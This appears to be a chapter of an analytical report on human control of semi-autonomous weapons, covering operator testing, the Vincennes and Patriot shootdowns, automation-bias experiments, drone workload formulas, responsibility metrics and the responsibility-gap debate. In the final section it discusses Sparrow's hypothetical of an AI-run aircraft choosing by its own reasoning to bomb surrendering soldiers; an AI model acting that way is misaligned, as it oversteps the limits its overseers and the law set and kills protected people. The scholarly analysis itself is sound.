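But mission command also depends on the subordinate's qualities. The commander and the subordinate must trust each other and share an understanding of the problem. A lieutenant who sees that the bridge she was told to destroy is full of refugees can work out that her commander would no longer want it destroyed. She can also refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish her if she obeys it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that some principles of mission command apply to machines only in certain contexts.

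Initiative makes a good lieutenant valuable, but it would be a fault in a semi-autonomous weapon if it extended to choosing targets. Command over such a weapon has to consist largely of limits that the weapon cannot reinterpret, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by control.

Replacing "control" with "command" would also leave all five questions about a transfer unanswered. A commander who has given clear orders and accepted full responsibility for the mission still won't know, once the link is down, that the vehicle has turned into the market.

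## Testing whether the operator can use the control in time

Suppose the drone's software prompts the operator to decide about some people near the marked vehicle, and the drone can still break off for another 15 seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a person who receives a decision without enough time or information was never really in control, even if the decision was formally theirs. Design documents can't establish whether the operator has enough of either, so somebody has to test this with real operators.

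### What to test

If the request takes a second to reach the operator and her answer takes a second to get back, she has 13 of the 15 seconds left. She may need three seconds to notice the prompt and five more to find the people in the picture, which leaves five to work out who they are and decide. These figures are invented, but testers can replace them with measured ones. They should start timing when the people come into view, because any delay before the software detects them also reduces the time she has.

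The operator also has to understand what is happening. Testers can check this by freezing a simulation without warning and asking her where the vehicle is heading, who is near it and what the drone will do if she doesn't answer.

The operator's freedom to refuse a target depends on her superiors as well as the software. Testers can plant targets that she ought to reject, such as an ambulance with its markings half hidden, and have an officer press her for results while she works. They need many of these targets, because rejecting every one in a short test is weak evidence that she would do so reliably.

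The test should resemble the operator's real working conditions. Someone who handles one drone well at nine in the morning may do much worse with five at the end of a night shift.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying about 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, an air-defence system that recorded the aircraft's movements and the buttons the crew pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could therefore compare the system's data with what the crew told their captain.

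The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilians shared with the Iranian air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. As the airliner approached, the crew's account drifted away from the data:

| Distance (nautical miles) | Data in the ship's system | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Civilian transponder code | Unknown, assumed enemy |
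| 34 | Civilian code, 6,160 feet | Military code, possible F-14 |
| 20 | Civilian code, about 10,000 feet and climbing | Iranian F-14 |
| 12 to 10 | 12,370 to 12,950 feet, climbing | Descending and speeding up |

The F-14 report began with a military transponder code that probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at the airport. A transponder answers radio queries with a code, and the airliner's sent only a civilian one. But the identification officer was using a separate display that did not follow a moving target unless he adjusted it by hand, and he left it pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The military code appeared only briefly and never entered the main system.

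The airliner climbed until the missiles hit it, but a petty officer called out that it was descending. The captain's adviser on air defence passed this on without looking at the readout on the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. The large screens the captain was using could not display altitude.

The time the crew had depends on when one starts counting. The missiles hit about seven minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft. The captain made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of a possible threat, and 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide. A manufacturer who says that operators have seven minutes to decide should therefore have to specify which operator this applies to and what that operator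 knows when the seven minutes begin.

Reading one number takes a couple of seconds, so the adviser had time to check the altitude. The reviewing officers disagreed about whether checking it would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had not answered any warning and was low enough to attack. Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more convincing, because the captain had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off for lack of corroborating evidence. He was apparently still open to persuasion when the next report, which was false, reached him.

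Navy doctors suggested that the petty officer had fallen into "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already believes. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later account by the Navy's chief historian, gives a different explanation. The computer had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed its number to 4131 and gave the old number to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him that it was descending. The official investigation ruled out a mix-up in which two tracks share a number, but its timeline records an operator briefly calling up 4474 and getting an aircraft 110 miles away.

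If Cox is right, better stress training would not have fixed the main problem. A reviewer should test whether operators notice when a label moves from one object to another. A label could also move this way when a drone's software loses a marked vehicle and finds a similar one.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without adequate checking, only partly explains the Vincennes case. The crew accepted the stray military code too easily, but then trusted one another over Aegis, which had the correct altitude. The investigators even thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

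The report recommended an option to display altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification display follow the selected aircraft. It also recommended that crews practise with targets that flew like airliners, and that the captain's air-defence adviser stop doubling as a radio operator. The Secretary of Defense approved the report with some modifications, but this does not show that the Navy carried out every recommendation or that the changes worked.

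The captain also had so little time partly because of his own decisions. According to Cox, after the gunboats fired near his helicopter, the captain took the ship back towards them at full speed and entered Iranian waters against standing orders. Once he was in a gun battle under a civilian air route, he had few good options left for dealing with an unidentified aircraft.

Crews still make similar mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift had changed in the ship's combat information centre, and that the new operators did not know that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had malfunctioned. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown, although the crew should have recognised them as friendly from "multiple data points". Air Force Times'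 *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also mentions a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Tests should therefore include a shift change and an unannounced component failure.

### Trained not to question Patriot

Patriot, the air-defence system that killed three allied airmen in 2003, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve firing, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), a first-hand account of how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

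Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in the crowded air below, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Early guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode, but it proved useful against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army began to trust it. Hawley warned against this trust in a working paper the following year. The Army then gave its operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

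On 22 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how the crew acted on the system's recommendation and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. They could have questioned the classification, but the Army had taught them that the system was reliable.

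Commanders then wanted a second check before each launch, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked onto an American F/A-18.

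The second look failed because it depended on a setting the officer did not have in mind. He made the decision while thinking he was postponing it. A reviewer could catch this kind of fault by asking operators, during an exercise, what will happen if they give a particular order.

An Army board thought the officer should have stopped the missile in flight, because there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. Both may be right, because the evidence may have been available, but a crew that trusts the machine has little reason to look for it.

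Hawley's best indication of how long crews had is Major General Michael Vane's phrase "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A minute might be enough for an operator who already knows which aircraft are nearby and what the system is doing, but an operator who has had nothing to do all day would have to spend much of that minute finding these things out.

After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. No more Iraqi missiles came, so it is unknown whether permission would have arrived in time. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and crews continued to move on before they became really proficient. In operational tests, similar mistakes still occurred when events departed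 from the script.

For about 20 years, American rules had required "positive human control" over such systems, without clearly defining it. Hawley writes that developers and users considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to how the armed forces acquire and develop software. Hawley likewise criticises programmes that fix detailed requirements at the start and then move in one direction through development, testing and use. If operators first try a system near the end of that process, testers can still find a dangerous display, but it may be too late to redesign it, and they may write a warning in the manual instead. A reviewer should ask when operators first used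 a working version and what the designers changed as a result.

### Experiments on following the machine

Accidents can't show how often people rely too much on a machine, because nobody investigates the occasions when the machine was right. Researchers have therefore used experiments to study this tendency, called automation bias. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, described it in a 2004 paper on time-critical decisions.

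Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested people's reliance on AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI aid. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an operator's judgment worse, by giving her confidence in the system without teaching her when it fails.

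In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, also from 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. Participants then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet people reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it did. To see how much this can reduce accuracy, suppose someone is right 70% of the time and a random adviser disagrees with her half the time. If she gives way in 60% of those disagreements, her accuracy falls to 58%.

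Both experiments used members of the public, who had no training with the system and knew that nobody would die. Soldiers might be more careful because the stakes are real, or less careful because they are tired and used to following procedures. The results are a good reason to test a weapon's own operators, but they do not predict how often those operators will make mistakes.

A reviewer also needs to know how well people do without the machine. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. If operators wrongly approve 5% of planted civilian targets with an AI aid and 10% without it, the 5% is bad but may be an improvement. Tests should therefore compare the same kinds of operators on the same targets,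 with and without the aid.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Adding drones reduces the time an operator has for each one. Researchers who study teams of people and robots often estimate how many one person can handle from two quantities. Neglect time, NT, is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long the person needs to deal with it. The estimate is

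N = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each drone can search a road by itself for five minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's time. While she deals with one drone, five others can run unattended, so she can handle N = 5/1 + 1 = 6 drones.

With six drones, however, she would be busy every second of her shift. In a 2007 experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse. The researchers suggested that performance begins to decline seriously when a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. In our example, that limit would reduce the number of drones from six to four.

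The simple formula also assumes that a drone never waits. In reality, two drones may need the operator at once, so that one has to queue. A drone may also need help before she has noticed. If W is the average waiting time from both causes, the estimate becomes

N = NT/(IT + W) + 1

If a drone that needs attention waits an average of 20 seconds in the queue and another 40 seconds for the operator to notice it, W is one minute. Then N = 5/(1 + 1) + 1 = 3.5, so she can manage three drones. In simulations published in 2008, Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that including such delays reduced the estimated capacity by up to 67%. Lost awareness was the main cause, and it lowered capacity by 36% even when the vehicles were so automated that the operator only had to handle exceptions.

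Three drones may still be too many during an attack, because the formula deals in averages. The operator of a searching drone can let it wait for a minute, but she can't do that with one that is 20 seconds from impact. Suppose she supervises six drones, each of which makes one 20-second final approach an hour, at random times. The chance that a given approach overlaps with at least one other is

1 − (1 − 40/3,600)⁵ ≈ 5.4%

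or about one approach in 18. The 40 seconds are there because another approach will overlap if it starts up to 20 seconds before or after. With three drones, the figure falls to about 2.2%. Real attacks would overlap more often than this, since targets such as convoys tend to appear together.

As a simple safeguard, the software could let only one drone per operator begin its final approach at a time, while the others keep circling. Some military opportunities would be lost, but the operator would never have to choose which of two attacks to watch. The reviewer should assess a second attack that she can't watch as unsupervised, even though a manufacturer may object that the limit wastes the drones' capacity, because she has no real chance to stop that attack.

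### A thousand targets in a day

Commentators often cite the first day of the American war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, as evidence that AI has sped up targeting beyond human control. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Pentagon news conference that American forces had struck "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours" (Sentinel Assam, *US strikes 1000 Iran targets in Operation Epic Fury*). A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds.

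That figure is a rate for the whole campaign, in which many teams were working at once. If the teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 2 hours and 24 minutes per target with 100 teams, or about seven minutes with five. The number of teams isn't public, so we can't tell from the total which estimate is closer.

Much of the work probably took place before the war. Caine described the operation as the result of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against these targets. Many of the targets were also fixed. Defense One (2026) lists headquarters, missile sites and command centres, though also ships and submarines. Planners can study a headquarters for months, so on the day of the strike somebody mainly has to confirm that nothing important has changed.

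The later pace fits this explanation. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from CENTCOM, which ran the war, reports more than 11,000 targets in the first 29 days. That is about 380 a day, or one every 3 minutes and 48 seconds. The first day's total was more than two and a half times this average, as one would expect if the planners had prepared a long list in advance, but also if software had generated many of the targets.

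Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says that AI-assisted systems helped achieve the first day's tempo. This is plausible, but the article gives no evidence for it. The published totals don't show how many targets came from software, how long anyone spent checking them, or how many of them a person rejected.

To judge the human part of such a campaign, a parliamentarian would need to ask how many person-minutes were spent on each target, separately for planned targets and for those that appeared during the operation. Averages could mislead here, too. If 900 planned targets each received ten hours of study and 100 new ones received two minutes each, the average would be about nine hours, which would hide how little study the new targets, the more worrying group, received.

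### What might help

Training is the most obvious remedy, and Hawley thinks it essential. He wants operators to practise on difficult cases, rather than repeat drills, until they know when to trust the system. The evidence that training works is mixed. The Army's partial reforms did not stop Patriot crews from making similar mistakes in tests, although Hawley would reply that the Army never tried the longer training he recommended. *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, a 2001 experiment on professional pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, found that training about automation bias had no effect. Lecturing operators on the danger of trusting machines is therefore probably not enough. Practice with a specific system's typical failures seems more promising, but a reviewer should ask for test results from before and after the training.

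Requiring the operator to justify her decision might also help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people using an automated aid made fewer errors of this kind if they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. However, the task was a simulated flight, not an attack. The 2001 study also tested on-screen prompts that told pilots to verify the automated information, and these had no effect either. Operators can easily dismiss a prompt, but they have a reason to check if they expect questions later.

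The required justification should state the evidence for the identification. If the Vincennes crew had had to explain why they called the aircraft an F-14, somebody might have noticed that their evidence was largely one code that had appeared briefly and never returned. Ticking a box beside "identification confirmed" would not have exposed this. Writing even one useful sentence could take ten seconds, so the drone's operator should give her reasons before she marks the vehicle.

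A commander can give operators more time by slowing the tempo, if the mission allows it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, leaving only late changes to be made during the mission. The commander could, for example, decide beforehand that the drone may not attack on market days, so that the operator doesn't have to weigh this in 15 seconds.

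More time is useful only if someone uses it to check something. The captain of the Vincennes deserves credit for holding fire for more than a minute and a half as the airliner came from 20 miles to about 10, but he ended up with worse information than he had started with. Slowing down also has military drawbacks. When the Air Force made Patriot crews ask permission for every shot, Hawley thought it effectively took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask. That objection doesn't usually apply to a drone over a road, because the drone can circle.

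The Vincennes case most directly supports an independent second view, though a single case is weak evidence. The frigate USS Sides was nearby and had its own radar. Cox writes that its captain saw a steady climb and no sign of a fighter's radar, and concluded that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. But he assumed that the Vincennes, a more advanced cruiser, had a better picture, so he did not pass on his assessment. On the Vincennes, the captain heard the petty officer's mistaken view that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported it, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently.

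Adding a second person to the same crew may achieve little. The 2001 experiment compared crews with pilots who worked alone and found that automation bias persisted in the crews. The Navy's finding on the Gettysburg, which Janes quotes, included a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", so having other people present did not help enough there either. A second observer needs a different source of information and must record an opinion before hearing the first observer's.

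For the drone, the second observer could be someone at headquarters who watches the road through another aircraft's camera. The software in the partnership described earlier can't fill this role, because it shares the operator's camera. If the second observer needs 20 seconds to form an opinion, she can't help with a request that expires in 15 unless she looks before the operator marks the vehicle. Testers should find out how often she disagrees when the operator is wrong, and whether anyone listens to her.

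## Measuring how much the operator decides

An operator can have plenty of time and a clear view of the road and still make no difference to what happens. In an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a weapon's operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise an attack every time a light goes on. Wiring the light directly to the weapon would produce the same attacks.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a model that measures the human's causal responsibility rather than blame. It estimates what share of the final action is the human's own contribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The person in the isolated room scores 0, and a person scores 1 if their decisions are statistically independent of the machine's output.

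### Uncertainty as a yardstick

Suppose an observer has to guess whether a drone will attack the next vehicle it films. If it attacks half of all vehicles, he is as uncertain as he can be, and information theorists put his uncertainty at 1 bit. If it attacks 1 in 20, he will usually be right to guess that it won't, and his uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits. If it never attacks, he has none. The name for this quantity is entropy:

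H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the final action and p(z) is the probability of each possible action.

Now the observer learns what the software recommended, Y. The average uncertainty he has left is H(Z | Y), and the human share is the proportion of his original uncertainty that remains:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

In the model, only the software and the human influence the action, so Douer and Meyer attribute to the human whatever part of the action the software's output can't predict. The general version of the formula accounts for everything the machine sensed and inferred, as well as what it recommended.

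In the simplest case, the software recommends an attack half the time, and the operator departs from its advice equally often in both directions. The drone then attacks half the time too, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a is the proportion of cases in which she follows the advice,

Resp(Z) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

At 70% agreement, this is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88. Other rates of agreement give these shares:

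| Operator agrees with the software | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

A share of 0.88 means that knowing the software's advice would hardly help predict what the operator did. It doesn't mean that she decided 88% of the attacks, since she overruled the software in only 30% of cases.

The rate of agreement isn't enough to work out the share, either. Suppose the software recommends attacking only 100 vehicles out of 2,000, and the operator again rejects 5% of its recommendations to attack and 5% of its recommendations not to. She attacks 95 of the 100 and 95 of the other 1,900. She still agrees with the software 95% of the time, but her share is now 0.63 instead of 0.29, because half of the attacks went against its advice.

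### When the software sees better than the operator

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself, while a human operator makes the final decision. The operator and the software each observe a different feature of the object, and their errors are unrelated. The operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the software is, and agrees with its designers about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

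Under these assumptions, her share depends mainly on how well she and the software can each tell targets from other objects. The usual measure is d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average target and the average non-target. Her share falls below 20% if the software's d′ is more than twice hers, and is close to zero if it is more than three times hers. When the two are equal, her share is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor, because unreliable advice gives her little reason to change her mind.

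The result changes if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious each kind of mistake is. With software three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is under 10% when she and the designers require equally strong evidence before attacking. It rises to 40–50% when their thresholds differ more than tenfold. An operator who worries much more about civilians than the designers did should therefore rely less on the software, even though it distinguishes targets from non-targets better than she does. A reviewer should ask which trade-off the designers chose. In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, wrongly attacking a non-target counts as less serious than missing a target. Few lawyers would accept that if the non-targets were civilians.

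Their model also gives the same score to a weapon that waits for approval and one that attacks unless the operator vetoes it. Douer and Meyer take this as a sign that the two may differ less than people think. But the model leaves out time, so its operator always answers. The difference is very large for the slow operator described earlier, who left 61% of requests unanswered.

### Ninety students and a set of rectangles

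Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Students in Tel Aviv, 60 in the first experiment and 30 in the second, played factory quality inspectors. They judged whether a rectangle on a screen was an intact item, which tended to be shorter, or a defective one, which tended to be longer. A small square turned red or green to show the software's classification.

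The researchers controlled how hard the rectangles were to tell apart, so that a participant could get about 69% or 87% right without help. They used software with the same two levels of accuracy. Each participant made 100 decisions with each of two systems, the first 50 of them mainly for practice. The first experiment gave these results:

| Person's accuracy alone | Software's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
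|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The second experiment repeated the condition with a predicted share of 12% and measured a share of 43%. It also tested equally sensitive software that raised the alarm much more readily, catching 99.6% of the defective items but wrongly flagging 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted that weak inspectors would rely on this software less, with a share of 73%, and the measured share was 85%.

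Across the six group averages, the correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98. This shows that the two rose together, not that they were equal. In a straight-line fit to the six pairs, the measured share rose by only about 0.58 points for each predicted point. In the condition where the model predicted 12%, the measured share was almost four times as large. A reviewer who calculated an operator's share from a weapon's specifications, without observing any operators, could misjudge it in the same way.

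The weak inspectors with good software overestimated their own ability. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square, so their larger share in the decisions made those decisions worse. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it shows that a design with a higher human share isn't necessarily better. Students who get immediate feedback on a simple task may behave very differently from soldiers, who may never learn whether they were right.

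Participants also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The weak inspectors gave themselves an average of 4.3 with the weak software and 2.5 with the good software. Felt and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 across the groups, but the ratings depended most on how good people thought the software was. Participants were also asked to rate whether "a human remains responsible" when using it. Weak inspectors with good software averaged 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. The two questions used different wording, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but people seem to think that someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

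Outside the laboratory, *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, 2019) calculated an operator's share of responsibility in handling a common fault in a dairy factory. The share was zero because the automation was so much better than the operator that she should have followed it every time.

Studies that have applied the model since 2025 are hard to find. Saad and Meyer (2024), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extended the approach to decisions whose circumstances change over time, which would suit a moving target better. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes the earlier information-theoretic work but develops a different metric, for people and machines moving through a shared space.

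### Random objections and careful agreement

An operator who never looks at the road and rejects 30% of the software's recommendations at random has a share of 0.88. If she tosses a coin for each decision, her share is 1. If she always does the opposite of what the software recommends, she reverses every outcome, but her share is 0 because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision.

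A careful operator might examine every vehicle, find that the software is right on 99 out of 100, and correct the other one. If her corrections fall equally in both directions, her share is 0.08. A colleague who approves everything without looking, but presses the wrong key once in a hundred cases, gets the same score. The formula also ignores the stakes, so a correction that saves a school bus counts no more than one that saves an empty truck.

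An operator can get a low score even without seeing the software's advice. Suppose she records her own verdict first, as recommended earlier for the drone, and then acts on it. If she and the software are each right 99% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree in about 98% of cases. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets, her share is 0.14, although the software had no influence on her. The remaining 0.86 reflects what their verdicts have in common, mostly because both judge the same vehicles correctly, so it is not the software's share.

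The quality of the software also affects the operator's score. If testers made the software wrong in 20% of cases, equally in both directions, and the careful operator caught every error, her share would rise to 0.72 even though she was no more careful than before.

The choice of records can matter even more. Suppose the software nominates half of all vehicles as targets, and the drone does not attack the rest, which the operator never sees. She approves 95% of the nominations. Her share is 0.14 when calculated over all the vehicles, but 1 when calculated from a log of only the nominated ones, because the software's recommendation is the same in every entry and so predicts nothing. A manufacturer could report either figure without falsifying any data. A reviewer should insist on the first, because the second leaves out the software's choice of which vehicles she sees.

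### Judging a single strike

Suppose the software recommends attacking a vehicle, and the operator sees children inside it and approves anyway. Over the past month she has agreed with the software 99% of the time, so her share of the decision is 0.08. Her low share does not excuse her, because the attack needed her approval, she knew what she was approving, and she could have refused.

A model by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern captures this better. It defines a person's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on her action. The operator's refusal would have stopped the attack with nothing else changed, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1. If two officers had both approved an attack that needed only one approval, N would be 1 and responsibility 1/2 for each. Douer and Meyer consider this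 model unsuitable for designing systems because it deals with one known set of actions and ignores probabilities, but an investigation into a single strike does start with one known set of actions.

Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that their original score can't be calculated for a single event. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, they therefore added two measures for investigators. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. The other estimates how reasonable her decision was, given everything she knew at the time.

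In their example, an alarm system flags an item. The chance of a real problem is 72% based on the alarm alone and 1% based on what the operator sees for herself. A rational person who combined the two would put it at 8%. By the first measure, the operator's own observations account for 79% of the information, since the combined estimate is much closer to hers than to the alarm's. She dismisses the alarm, but the problem is real. By the second measure, her decision was entirely reasonable, because a rational person would have done the same and been wrong 8% of the time.

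This is a sensible way to avoid judging people by results alone, but the second measure has two problems. It equals e^(U − U*), where U is the expected value of the operator's action and U* is the expected value of the best available action. If the two differ by one unit, her decision is 37% reasonable. Multiplying every value by ten only changes the units, yet it makes the same decision about 0.005% reasonable. The values in the formula are also the operator's own, so an operator who cared nothing about bystanders could get a perfect score for killing them. Investigators would need to use legally acceptable values instead, and they would still face the old difficulty of putting lives and military gain on one scale.

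### What a reviewer can infer from a low score

Douer and Meyer describe their model as a first step. It assumes that the human and the machine behave consistently over time, so learning, fatigue or a software update can make an old score useless. They suggest recalculating the score at different times to see whether it stabilizes, and varying uncertain inputs to see how much the result changes. This is good advice, but it takes a lot of data. For example, an operator who departs from the software's advice in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of never doing so in 100 trials, which would give her a score of 0.

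They also argue that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Holding an operator responsible when she contributes almost nothing may expose her to unfair legal liability and self-blame. They expect future weapons to tell fighters from civilians better than people do, which would make low scores common. They are right about the person in the isolated room, whose approval protects nobody. But a low average score is weak evidence that a human is unnecessary, since she may be there to catch one rare and terrible mistake.

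A reviewer can safely infer an upper limit on how many errors the operator corrects. Suppose tests show that the software misjudges 5% of vehicles, and the operator departs from its advice on 1%. Even if every departure corrects an error, she misses four out of five errors. The manufacturer then can't claim that human approval makes up for the software's mistakes. This calculation requires the raw counts of agreement and disagreement, which a reviewer should request along with the score.

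To find out why the score is low, testers can have the software recommend some of the planted targets described earlier. If the operator rejects nearly all of them, her low score in normal use probably means the software is usually right. If she approves most of them, the reviewer should assess the weapon as if the software were choosing the targets.

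## Deciding who answers for a wrongful attack

An operator who approves whatever the software recommends has hardly chosen the target, so it may be unfair to blame her if the attack kills a family. Some philosophers think it may be unfair to blame anyone else either.

### Why there may be nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias, who later criticised Arkin's governor, described the problem in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what their machines do because they can predict and control the machines' behaviour. But a machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. One of his examples was software that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images. If nobody can predict or control what such a machine does, nobody is to blame by the usual standard when it does harm.

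Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. In his example, an aircraft run by advanced artificial intelligence bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that here there would be nobody to try:

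1. Nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. An autonomous machine can also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for these would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
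3. The commander is not to blame if the machine really chose the target. An artillery officer answers for shells that go astray, but shells don't choose where to land.
4. The machine is not to blame either, because blaming it makes sense only if we could punish it, and it can't suffer.
5. Since nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't control but who don't understand those choices well enough to deserve punishment. An army could punish the commander anyway, but Sparrow thinks using the weapon would then be unfair to the commander instead of to its victims.

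The argument depends on the claim that someone must be able to answer for deaths in war. Sparrow defends it by saying that if nobody takes responsibility for killing people, we treat them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for the same reason.

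### A target that a person chose

Sparrow's argument is much weaker against our drone, because the operator chose the target vehicle. He regards existing guided weapons as similar to artillery, so the people who use them remain responsible when they go astray. The designers also have less of an excuse if the drone flies with the same version of the software they tested. Miller (2025) thinks that a learning weapon may be fairly predictable if it can't update itself during a mission. Sparrow's argument that the machine itself can't be held responsible still holds, since nobody could punish it.

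Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He doubts that the requirement would last, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can attack the radio links that approval depends on. Armed forces would then want weapons that can operate without approval. The drone already has to function without its operator for up to 20 seconds.

One version of the problem arises even if a person makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft as icons that software has labelled as friends or enemies. If the software mislabels a friendly aircraft and the pilot shoots it down, he has made the decision without being able to check the label. The drone's operator is in the same position if she marks a pickup because the software labelled it "military".

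This seems more like a reason to examine earlier decisions than a true responsibility gap. If the operator reasonably trusted the label, an investigator can ask who told her it was reliable and what evidence they had. The manufacturer's tests may have been unrepresentative, or a commander may never have asked about them.

### Blame for taking the risk

Royakkers and Olsthoorn argue in *Lethal Military Robots* (2018) that responsibility normally lies with the commander, even for a weapon that learns, because people still plan the operation, set its limits and decide to use the weapon. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can have enough control over a weapon to be responsible for the harm it does, even if they don't control its every action.

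Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, agrees that the gap argument too readily excuses the people who deploy a weapon. A commander may be unable to predict what the weapon will do at a particular second, but he can know that it is likely to do something unexpected. If he sends it among civilians anyway, he imposes a risk on them and is responsible for that risk, whether it is reasonable or reckless.

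This reply is convincing, though it changes what the commander is to blame for. Suppose two commanders launch identical drones over similar roads, each knowing the link is poor. One vehicle enters a market and the other doesn't. The commanders took the same risk, and philosophers disagree about whether bad luck makes one of them more to blame. A reviewer doesn't need to settle this, because the risk is what a commander can control before launch.

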